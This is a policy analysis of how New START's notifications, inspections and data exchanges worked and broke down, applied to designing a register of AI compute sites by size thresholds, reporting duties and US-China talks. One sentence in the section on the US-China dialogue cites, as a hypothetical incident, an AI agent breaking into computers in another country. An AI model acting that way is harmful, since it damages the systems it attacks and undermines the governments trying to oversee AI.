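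The US Senate had anticipated trouble over conversion procedures, but it expected the doubtful cases to be Russian. When it approved the treaty in December 2010, it required the administration to certify each year that the procedures had not created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or else to give Congress a list of any Russian procedures that remained ambiguous after a demonstration and explain what it had done about each one. The US State Department was still reporting under this condition in January 2025. The condition did nothing to resolve Russia's concerns.

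The dispute was never publicly resolved. In 2017 the two governments reportedly considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but did not issue one. By October 2018 Russia was calling the perceived breach "unacceptable", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018). The parties nevertheless extended the treaty in February 2021. That May, The New Daily (2021) reported that the Russian ministry had repeated the complaint with the same figures of 56 launchers, 41 bombers and four silos. The United States replied that it fully complied with the treaty and stood by its conversion procedures, according to Worthy News' *Russia Raises Concerns Over U.S. Implementation of Arms Control Treaty*.

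The two sides then had no forum in which to discuss the matter. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia called off a commission meeting planned for November 2022 in Egypt and later refused to reschedule it, citing American rhetoric and actions related to the war in Ukraine. In March 2023, after Russia had suspended its participation, the United States proposed an emergency session, which Russia also rejected.

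The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) cites unsatisfactory implementation of "certain aspects" of the treaty as part of the background to Russia's suspension of it. Those aspects probably included the converted tubes and bombers, since Russia had complained about them for at least five years before the suspension. But Russia agreed to extend the treaty in 2021 despite this disagreement, so the conversions alone are a poor explanation for the suspension.

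### How a facility was struck off

A party could close a facility for treaty purposes without demolishing it. Under New START, a facility counted as eliminated once the party had removed or eliminated all the treaty-limited items there. The owner could then use the buildings for anything else consistent with the treaty, such as storing tractor parts in a former missile depot. Missiles could still pass through the site and bombers could visit, but the party could not keep either there.

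Fixed shelters for mobile missile launchers were an exception. The owner had to remove the structure above the foundation and leave the foundation visible, so that satellites could confirm that no launcher was using it. An empty depot did not have to be demolished because it lacked the shelters' specialized role in keeping missiles ready to launch.

The commentary applies the three notifications to facilities as well as weapons. They suit demolition better than the gradual emptying of a depot. A crew knows when it starts to dig up a silo, but missiles also leave a depot for ordinary reasons, so the first departure may look the same whether or not the owner plans to close the site. The completion notice was more useful, because in it the owner declared that nothing subject to the treaty remained.

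START I had a separate check for the claim that a facility had been eliminated, called the close-out inspection. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the other party could visit within 60 days after notification of the elimination. It had to give at least 72 hours' notice and name the site and type of inspection in advance. This gave the owner time to prepare, but the owner had already claimed that the site was empty, and inspectors came to confirm that it met the elimination standards.

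An announced close-out inspection could not show that the site would stay empty, so START I also allowed later inspections of the site as a formerly declared facility. These were made at short notice, like the first inspection of a new site, and could begin once the close-out inspection had taken place or the 60 days had passed without one. The inspecting party could make three a year across all closed facilities, no more than two of them at the same site. An owner that brought missiles back to a depot after its close-out inspection would have risked discovery for as long as the treaty was in force.

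In the earlier example, Russia opened a depot in 1997. If Russia had removed the last missile and notified the depot's elimination on 1 March 2003, the United States would have had 60 days, until 30 April, to carry out a close-out inspection. If it had inspected on 20 March, it could have returned at short notice from then on. If it had not inspected, its right to visit at short notice would have begun when the 60 days ended.

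New START had no close-out inspection. Visits to formerly declared facilities counted against the same Type Two quota as visits to working depots, repair plants and eliminated silos, and again a party could visit any one facility at most twice a year. Each American visit to an empty Russian depot therefore left one fewer for the other sites. Under START I, the three visits to closed sites had a separate quota, so using them did not reduce the number of inspections elsewhere.

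The right covered only facilities that had been open to inspection before they closed. Inspectors could search the area within the boundary on the site diagram for up to 24 hours to confirm that the owner was not using the site in breach of the treaty. If the site was now a base for converted bombers, inspectors could instead choose three of the bombers and check that these still could not carry nuclear weapons.

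Both treaties kept a record of closed facilities. Under New START, these facilities stayed in the database on a separate list, which was empty when the treaty entered into force and grew as the parties reported closures. Without that list, a party could have reported a site closed to end inspections there, then brought missiles back.

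## How well did updates and inspections keep the record accurate?

New START relied on five-day notifications, inspections and data updates every six months to keep the treaty database accurate. The parties ran this system in full for nine years and then abandoned it piece by piece between 2020 and 2023, so its history gives some evidence of what each piece contributed.

### Five days and six months

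New START's first six-month period began on 1 March 2011, the first day of the month after the treaty entered into force. Each side had 30 days after each period ended to send its new data, so the updates came every March and September.

If the recipient lost a five-day notification or entered it wrongly, its total for that base stayed wrong until the next full update. The recipient could then compare the new figures with its own totals from six months of notifications. Any difference meant a lost message, a clerical mistake or a movement that the other side had not reported.

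If an inspector found a missile missing, the host might explain that it had left for a repair plant two days earlier. The host then had three days left to send a notification with the date of the move. If it sent none, the explanation would have counted against the host.

Warhead numbers were updated only on the slower schedule. START I credited every missile of a given type with a fixed number of warheads, so a change in the number of missiles automatically changed the warhead total, which could be far from the real number. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the last START I exchange, in July 2009, credited the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

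Under this rule, a crew could change the warhead total by adding or removing a reentry vehicle without moving the missile. Each party declared its totals twice a year rather than reporting every such change. It gave the overall number of warheads, the numbers on ICBMs and on SLBMs, and the number at each missile or submarine base. The negotiators probably chose twice-yearly totals because a running account would have shown how each missile was armed, which neither military would have wanted to reveal, and because satellites could not have confirmed the individual changes anyway.

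The five-day notices still gave indirect evidence about warheads, as the US State Department explained in its report on 2024. Suppose a submarine went into long-term maintenance and its 16 missiles became non-deployed. If the last update implied an average of four warheads per missile, the other side could infer that the deployed total had fallen by about 64. Swings of this size were normal. Between March and September 2022, the American total fell from 1,515 to 1,420, and the Russian total rose from 1,474 to 1,549. (Six months would be a longer time at an AI site, where the hardware can change faster.)

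### Matching a missile to its entry

A total can be right even when the list behind it is wrong. If a base was supposed to have 60 missiles and had 60, inspectors who only counted them would have found no problem, even if the owner had replaced a listed missile with an unreported one.

Unique identifiers let inspectors check individual missiles against the database. A new missile's number entered the database when the missile left the factory, and later notices repeated it when the missile went to a depot, into a silo, back out for maintenance and finally to destruction. If an inspector found a number that was not in the database, the missile was undeclared. If the database listed the missile at another base, the owner had sent a late notice or a false one.

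The method was limited because each party numbered its own missiles and could have put the same number on two of them. Inspectors would have noticed only if they had seen both or had found one in the wrong place. But a duplicate would have risked detection at any base open to inspection while the other missile was listed elsewhere, so the owner would have had to keep it hidden or move the two together.

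### What the inspectors could sample

START I allowed each side 15 routine and suspect-site inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility. In suspect-site inspections, inspectors checked for secret assembly of mobile missiles at sites on an agreed list, three for each side. After an exercise in which mobile launchers left their bases, the other side could randomly choose up to 40 percent of the bases involved and verify that the launchers had come back or that the owner could account for them, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. New START dropped this post-exercise inspection.

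Ten of New START's 18 inspections a year were Type One visits to operational bases, and the other eight were Type Two. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice of an inspection, but its team normally named the site only in the four hours after landing. The host therefore could not use the notice period to prepare a particular base.

At a missile or submarine base, the host told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles themselves. They could check at most ten missiles a year this way, out of several hundred.

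Even a small sample can put a cheater at serious risk. Suppose Russia had given false numbers for one in ten missiles at every base. One random choice would have had a 10 percent chance of exposing a false number, and ten choices would have had a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of exposing at least one. Over two years, the chance would have risen to 88 percent. If Russia had lied about only one missile in a hundred, ten choices would have exposed a false number about 10 percent of the time. These figures assume that the inspectors used all ten visits each year at missile and submarine bases and counted correctly.

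The inspections were thus good at deterring large deceptions and poor at finding a few extra warheads. They could not directly check whether the total was within the limit of 1,550. The number of warheads at a base could lawfully have changed since the last update, so a difference between the old figure and the host's new declaration did not prove a violation. To check the total, inspectors would have had to count the warheads at every base on the same day.

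### Twelve years of messages

The published totals show heavy and regular use of updates and inspections. The early figures come from the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The later ones come from the Arms Control Association, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, and *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal review published for the American Society of International Law.

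| Date | Notifications exchanged | Inspections by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | More than 2,300 | 46 |
| 2020 | 19,852 | 328 |
| Mid-2022 | 24,296 | 328 |
| 1 February 2023 | 25,449 | 328 |

The total in the last row averages about 2,100 notifications a year, or nearly six a day. The final total was somewhat higher, because Russia sent messages for another four weeks and the United States for another four months. The number of inspections, 328, is almost exactly what the treaty allowed. Both sides would have made 324 by using their full quotas for nine years, and the other four could have taken place in the weeks before inspections stopped in March 2020.

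The State Department also counted 19 meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission and 42 data exchanges by February 2023. The figure of 42 is hard to reconcile with the schedule, which gives 24 rounds through September 2022, including the opening data, or 48 submissions if each side's data count separately.

These figures show how often inspectors visited, but not how often they found errors, such as a missile where the database listed none. In 2012 the State Department said that the exchanges gave a very detailed picture of Russian forces and that inspections let each side confirm the data. This favorable judgment came from the department that had negotiated the treaty, but the department's later findings were consistent with it. It certified Russian compliance as late as 2022 and first found Russia in breach in January 2023, for refusing inspections and commission meetings rather than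 for sending false data. The public cannot fully check these judgments because the department put part of its findings in a classified annex.

### How the exchange stopped

Inspections stopped first, in March 2020, when the two governments agreed to pause them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Notifications and data updates continued. Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, complained that the State Department had praised the verification regime in a February 2021 fact sheet without mentioning the pause. He found the first acknowledgment of it in the department's 2022 compliance report, which also certified Russian compliance. His criticism of the department's silence is fair, because by then the certification rested on Russia's own declarations and American intelligence, with no recent inspections to help check one against the other.

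The United States and Russia still exchanged their New START figures a few days after the invasion of Ukraine began, as Bugos (2022) reported in *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

In June 2022, the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it notified Russia of an inspection. Within a day, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so only one side could inspect. The United States replied that the exemption clause applied to specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had not cited any.

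The American reading is more convincing, because exempting every site at once would have let either party cancel inspections whenever it liked. Russia had also not tested its complaint about travel. It had not announced an inspection team since 25 February 2020, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia then called off the November commission session, where the two sides were to discuss the problem, and that the decision was made "at the political level". In January 2023, the United States found Russia in breach for refusing inspections and failing to meet. The association also reported that three Democratic senators who had supported arms control with Russia warned that compliance with New START would be critical to the Senate's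 view of any later treaty.

President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Foreign Ministry said that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and that circumstances had fundamentally changed since the two countries signed the treaty. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits and to go on announcing missile launches, but it stopped sending its other notifications a week later.

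The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and withheld the data update due on 30 March. On 1 June, it stopped its own notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and said it would not send telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. It called these steps countermeasures, which international law permits a state to take to bring another back into compliance. It offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not.

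| Period | Inspections | Five-day notifications | Six-month data |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Both sides | Both sides | Both sides |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | None | Both sides | Both sides |
| March to May 2023 | None | United States only | None, but the United States published its totals |
| June 2023 to 5 February 2026 | None | None | None |

In June 2023, the United States was still sending two other kinds of message, announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement and major exercises under one from 1989. Both agreements were separate from New START, so its suspension and later expiry did not cancel them.

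Only the pandemic pause in inspections had a practical cause. The message formats and the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers kept working after the pause began, and the parties exchanged about 5,600 notifications between the 2020 count and February 2023 without any inspections. Every later step in the breakdown was a decision by one of the governments. The treaty's design made those decisions easier, since the exemption clause was open to dispute and the commission could not meet if one side stayed away. But tighter wording would probably not have kept inspectors traveling to Russian missile bases while the United States was arming Ukraine.

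### What each side still knew

After notifications stopped, the list of bases stayed accurate longest, because silos, submarine piers and airfields do not move and satellites can see them. The record of where each missile was began to go out of date within days. A satellite might photograph a missile being moved, but the image could not show its serial number. After a few years of unreported moves, the two sides would probably have needed a new full data exchange, and perhaps baseline inspections like those of START I, before the identifiers were useful again.

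The warhead count became unreliable almost at once on the Russian side, because Russia was so close to the limit. Its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, compares with the ceilings as follows:

| Limited item | Ceiling | Russian total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 540 | 160 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 41 |

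Two more warheads would have put Russia over the limit, and its warhead total had risen by 75 in the previous six months. When Russia did not send the next update in March 2023, the United States could no longer verify from treaty data that Russia was under the limit. The other two totals were much less sensitive to a missed update, and satellites could help check them.

The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not carry out large-scale activity above the New START limits in 2024. It thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It described this as a serious compliance concern but did not think Russia's violations threatened American national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the estimate came from national technical means, without inspectors.

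Nearly two years after the last notification, and more than four after the last inspection, American intelligence could still rule out a large breach but not a small one. The department conceded that restoring the data and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number of warheads. They would have reduced that uncertainty, though, and given American officials information to cite when they raised their concern with Russia. As late as December 2024, Russia said that it intended to respect the limits but declined to discuss the matter or provide information.

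Russia lost information too, though it started with more room for error. In May 2023 the United States published its totals for 1 March, which were 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. It could have added 131 warheads without exceeding the limit. The information Russia lost mattered most for the total of 800, which still depended on the disputed conversions.

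### Since the expiry

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but he had apparently not answered the offer when New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day he called for a new and "modernized" treaty. On 11 February, Russian officials said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

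This was a statement of intent by one side. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov, asked about reports of an informal six-month extension, said he could imagine only a formal one. He also said both sides saw the need to begin talks quickly. The two countries did agree to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. But the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026) reported that on 16 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to observe the old limits.

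Talks had still not begun by the autumn. The United States wanted China in any new agreement, and China refused to join. In August, after six months without controls, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States had declined a dialogue under current conditions. On 28 September, Peskov said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Putin, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Agreeing on that need does not oblige any country to send data.

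The missing information matters more now that no treaty limits the numbers. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, because each boat would have to return to port. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could also reopen the launch tubes it disabled under New START. A law of July 2025 set aside $62 million for that work from March 2026, and the Federation expected it to take several months, if not years. The ability to reopen the tubes supports Russia's old complaint that the conversions were reversible, but the time required supports the American view that Russia would have had some warning.

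The most developed proposal for a replacement uses satellites instead of inspectors. Igor Morić of Princeton and a contributor to the Federation's analysis propose "cooperative technical means", in which states would agree to monitor one another with their own or commercial satellites. They think this could verify the number of fixed and mobile missile launchers and track heavy bombers. The Congressional Research Service also mentions more modest steps that some experts favor, such as exchanging data or promising not to interfere with the other side's satellites, a protection that New START had provided. Satellites could replace much of the old system for counting launchers, but they would be less useful for counting warheads, whose number was already the least certain figure after the exchanges stopped.

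## What would a register of AI compute sites have to list?

A register of AI compute sites would need a minimum site size, because universities, hospitals and small companies also own accelerators, and no government would want to list them all. The negotiators of START I and New START never had to set one, because a single missile was enough to make a depot a declared facility. The register would also need rules for what counts as one site and who reports it. The question of who should report hardly arose under the treaties, because the parties owned their missile bases.

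### The existing proposals

Large computing sites are easier to monitor than data and algorithms, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, and several groups have proposed tracking these sites. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise those above 10²². To enforce this, each state would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility and send a register of these clusters to an international technical body. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. The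 H100 is an accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects, which are the equipment that links the chips. States would have to update it at least every 90 days. Most of these fields have counterparts in the New START database, and Scher and colleagues cite START I's exchange of coordinates as a precedent. Interconnects have no counterpart there, because links between missiles did not affect a missile count. The register would not list a site's owner, user or purpose. The draft deals with purpose separately, through continuous monitoring of how the chips are used. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

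*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known strategy paper on the subject, proposes records of chips but no register of sites. Sellers of high-end chips would apply for a license that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centers and compare the chips there with the declared inventory, with help from tamper-evident cameras. The main purpose is to keep chips away from smugglers and terrorists, so the records would go to a national licensing agency and not to a rival state. The paper also says that satellites can easily detect "undeclared datacenters", which implies a list of declared ones, but it does not specify who would keep the list or how large a data center would have to be to be included.

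Hendrycks and his co-authors are skeptical of a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and that a ban without means of verification would be "toothless". But they want rivals to demand transparency from each other, including inspections, so that a state can tell a dangerous project from a data center running consumer services. A register would help with that even if the parties agreed on no limits.

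Other researchers have concentrated on what happens inside a site once its location is known. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary, an ideal scheme would show one state that another was following the rules while protecting both states' most important secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts the possible methods into layers on the chip, outside the chip and among the staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a simpler method that could start immediately, in which inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. All of these methods require knowing where the site is. The earlier *Verification methods for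 international AI agreements* (2024) treats an unauthorized data center as a violation distinct from unauthorized training, and it would be hard to call a data center unauthorized without a list of authorized ones.

### How small a site to include

A low threshold covers more of the sites that matter but makes the register harder to check. The table below compares four possible cutoffs. The training times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips process 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed. The power figures assume 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling. A 2024 US proposal, described below, would have required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the amount used in the fourth column.

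| Cutoff in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably relatively easy |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 because an owner just below that size would need two years to reach the banned amount of training. That suits a ban at 10²⁴ operations, but it would also put any laboratory with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building on the register. Foreign intelligence services would have little chance of finding unregistered clusters this small. The draft relies on domestic authorities to find these through sales records, mandatory reporting and, if necessary,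 the police, which works only if the state wants to find them. Scher and colleagues concede that centralizing chips may not give enough assurance if a government undermines its own search.

They also mention a staged version, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. For a first register between rivals, 10,000 looks like the better cutoff. They think intelligence services could probably track sites down to about that size, so each side would have some way to notice an omission. The drawback is that a site of 9,000 chips could complete a very large training run in a little over four months without appearing on the list. An owner could also build several such sites, so the register would need a rule, like the one in the draft, against splitting a cluster to stay below the cutoff. The draft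 also lets the technical body require a state to move its chips into fewer places.

### Four ways to measure a site

The size of a data center can mean its electrical power, its number of accelerators, its total computing rate or the speed of its network. The choice of measure affects which sites the register would have to list.

Colossus, a campus in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful test because its owner, xAI, announced its size. It opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s and has grown since. For comparison, suppose a company has 120,000 H100s split equally between two buildings, North Hall and South Hall, which are a few kilometers apart and connected by optical fiber. In the table, the power cutoff is only an illustration. The accelerator cutoff comes from the staged version of the draft treaty, and the other two cutoffs come from the US proposal of 2024.

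| Measure and cutoff | Colossus in 2024 | Each hall alone | Both halls together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: 100 MW | About 150 MW, qualifies | About 90 MW, falls short | About 180 MW, qualifies |
| Accelerators: 100,000 | 100,000, just qualifies | 60,000, falls short | 120,000, qualifies |
| Computing rate: 10²⁰ operations a second | 9.9 × 10¹⁹, just falls short | 5.9 × 10¹⁹, falls short | 1.2 × 10²⁰, qualifies |
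| Network: 300 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s per chip, qualifies | 400 Gbit/s per chip, qualifies | Depends on the fiber link |

Electrical power is the easiest of the four to estimate from outside, because a large site needs substations, cooling equipment and sometimes its own generators. But an ordinary cloud data center or a bitcoin mine can use as much power as an AI site, so a register based on power alone would include many places with few accelerators. Newer chips also do more calculations per watt, so a cutoff of 100 megawatts would allow more unlisted computing with every generation of chips unless the parties kept lowering it.

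Counting accelerators would exclude the bitcoin mine, but it would treat fast and slow chips alike. Nvidia's later B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so 44,000 B200s would match the original Colossus but fall well under a cutoff of 100,000 accelerators. The parties would also have to agree on what an accelerator is. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and their draft avoids relying on one by measuring a cluster's total capacity.

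Total computing rate is the measure closest to the register's purpose, but it depends on the number format. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for AI. The table uses the 16-bit rate, at which Colossus falls about 1,100 chips short of the cutoff. At the 8-bit rate, it would have almost double the required figure. The draft treaty's measure avoids this ambiguity by multiplying the rate by the number of bits, so an H100 scores about 15,800 in either format. Outsiders cannot observe the rate directly, so an inspector would have to identify the chips, count them and multiply by the rate per chip.

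Network speed is more useful for deciding whether two buildings are one site than for measuring a site's size, since even two servers in a university basement can have a very fast connection. According to Scher and colleagues, training with the methods of 2025 needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Two halls joined only by a slow link would have been less useful for training one model than the same chips under one roof.

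The US proposal covered clusters that had both a network of at least 300 Gbit/s and a rate of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, so a company could avoid reporting by failing either condition. If the link between the two halls carried only 200 Gbit/s, the company could have argued that it had two clusters, each too small to report. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they stand in the same place, have links above 25 Gbit/s, or work together on a task, so a company would have to avoid all three for its chips to count separately. The two halls would count as one cluster, and each would be far above the draft's limit on its own anyway.

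Any network cutoff may also go out of date. If developers learn to train large models over slow links, separate buildings will become as useful as a single campus. Scher and colleagues restrict research on such methods in their draft because of this risk. A more durable rule would set the threshold by computing rate and add together all the buildings that one developer uses for the same job, whatever the speed of the links between them. But inspectors would find it harder to establish what counts as the same job than to measure the speed of a link.

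### What governments have tried

The 2024 proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, which published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that September as a draft rule on models and computing clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months. Reporting plans in advance would have gone further than START I, under which a party could build and equip a depot before reporting it.

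The cluster threshold was about 6,300 times as high as the one in the draft treaty. Only the few largest sites in the country would have met it. That was reasonable because the reports would have gone only to the US government, which wanted to know about its own industry and could ask follow-up questions.

The rule was based mainly on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

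This proposal is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of AI chips. According to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, the Commerce Department told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce that rule, and the government withdrew a draft of a further export rule on 13 March 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported that a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration. Neither export rule would have created a register of sites inside the United States.

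The European Union has a register of data centers, although its purpose is to save energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires reports on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s and their servers. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Operators report information such as floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and waste heat. They do not have to report how many accelerators a site has or whether it trains AI models. The directive also exempts data centers used only for defense and civil protection, which are among the sites a rival state would most want listed.

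This register shows that a government can collect reports from thousands of commercial sites with a reporting threshold far below 10,000 accelerators. It is weaker evidence about an arms control register, because the owner of an EU data center has little reason to hide its water use from a foreign power.

### Who would report

The companies involved in an AI site each know different things about it. Suppose a property fund owns the land and building at North Hall, a data center company operates it, a leasing company owns the chips, and an AI developer rents them. The fund knows where the boundary is. The operator knows how much power the site uses and who may enter. The leasing company should have the serial numbers, and only the developer knows for certain whether it is training a model.

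The Commerce Department's proposal placed the reporting duty on "covered U.S. persons" who developed large models or who acquired or possessed large clusters. At North Hall, both the operator and the leasing company might plausibly count as possessing the cluster. If both reported it without a common site number, the government might count 120,000 chips instead of 60,000, and if each assumed that the other had reported it, the government would count none.

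The operator is probably the best choice for a single responsible reporter. It controls the building and is there every day, and inspectors would need its cooperation to get in. National law would have to require the chip owner and the tenant to give the operator any information it lacked, or to send commercially sensitive information directly to the government. The government would then pass the entry to the other party and answer for its accuracy, as the United States and Russia did for their bases, even if a leasing company had supplied false information.

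Military and intelligence data centers would need separate treatment, since their operators might refuse to name a tenant or describe the work. The draft treaty requires states to declare those above the threshold but allows less intrusive inspection of them. Scher and colleagues warn that other states might regard such exceptions as unfair.

Sites in third countries are harder to cover. An American company might operate a data center in the Persian Gulf for a tenant from another country. The draft treaty makes each state responsible for clusters within its own jurisdiction, which works if nearly every state joins. Under that rule, a register between only the United States and China would omit the Gulf site, and either country could keep its largest sites off the list by building them abroad. The alternative is to make each party report the sites its companies operate anywhere in the world.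 This would close most of the gap, but a tenant could still rent from a company based in a third country, and inspectors could not visit a site without the host country's consent.

A similar problem arose with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the United States had missile sites in five Western European countries. Those countries signed a separate agreement that let Soviet inspectors in. They were American allies and had already accepted the missiles. A country that hosts data centers for both American and Chinese customers might be less willing to admit inspectors.

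Export controls could supply some of the missing information. The AI Diffusion Rule set up programs for approved foreign buyers, with security and reporting conditions, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The licenses that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose would record where exported chips went. But such records would cover only chips subject to American export controls, and China would have to trust the American account of them.

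Trump may try to deal with foreign sites more directly. On 20 November 2026 he said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If the government enforced this, fewer new American sites would fall outside a bilateral register. The ban would not affect Chinese companies, and it is unclear what would happen to American sites already operating abroad.

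### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have a forum in which they could discuss a register, but there is no public sign that they have done so. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's Foreign Ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a communication channel for incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

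Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. His list did not include data centers or chips. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but according to KJZZ he did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

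The incident channel is more like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers than the treaty database. It would carry a warning after something had gone wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A register would also need a domestic duty to report and a common threshold.

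Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the talks can go much further. He said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is more hopeful and urges governments to support work on verification tools so the two countries could slow automated AI development without having to trust each other naively. These positions are compatible, because better tools would make an agreement easier to check, while McGuire's objection is that neither side has enough reason to want one. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated over nuclear arms for about two decades before they signed START I.

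### A specimen entry

The following entry for North Hall uses the register fields in the draft treaty and adds others needed because of the problems above. It treats the halls as two sites with a declared link, so inspectors have one address for each building. The threshold applies to the halls' combined computing rate.

| Field | Specimen entry | Could another state check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
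| Name and location | North Hall, Ohio, United States; coordinates and site diagram | Yes, by satellite |
| Status | In operation since March 2026 | Approximately, from construction and cooling activity |
| Responsible reporter | The data center company that operates the site | Sometimes, from company announcements |
| Other parties | Landowner, chip owner and main tenant, each by name | The landowner often, from public records; the others less often |
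| Declared use | Training and running AI models | No |
| Maximum power | 90 MW, all from the grid | Within a range, from substations, cooling equipment and heat |
| Accelerators | 60,000 H100s; serial numbers in a confidential annex | No, though the power supply sets a rough upper limit |
| Computing rate | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at 16 bits | No |
| Internal network | 400 Gbit/s per chip | No |
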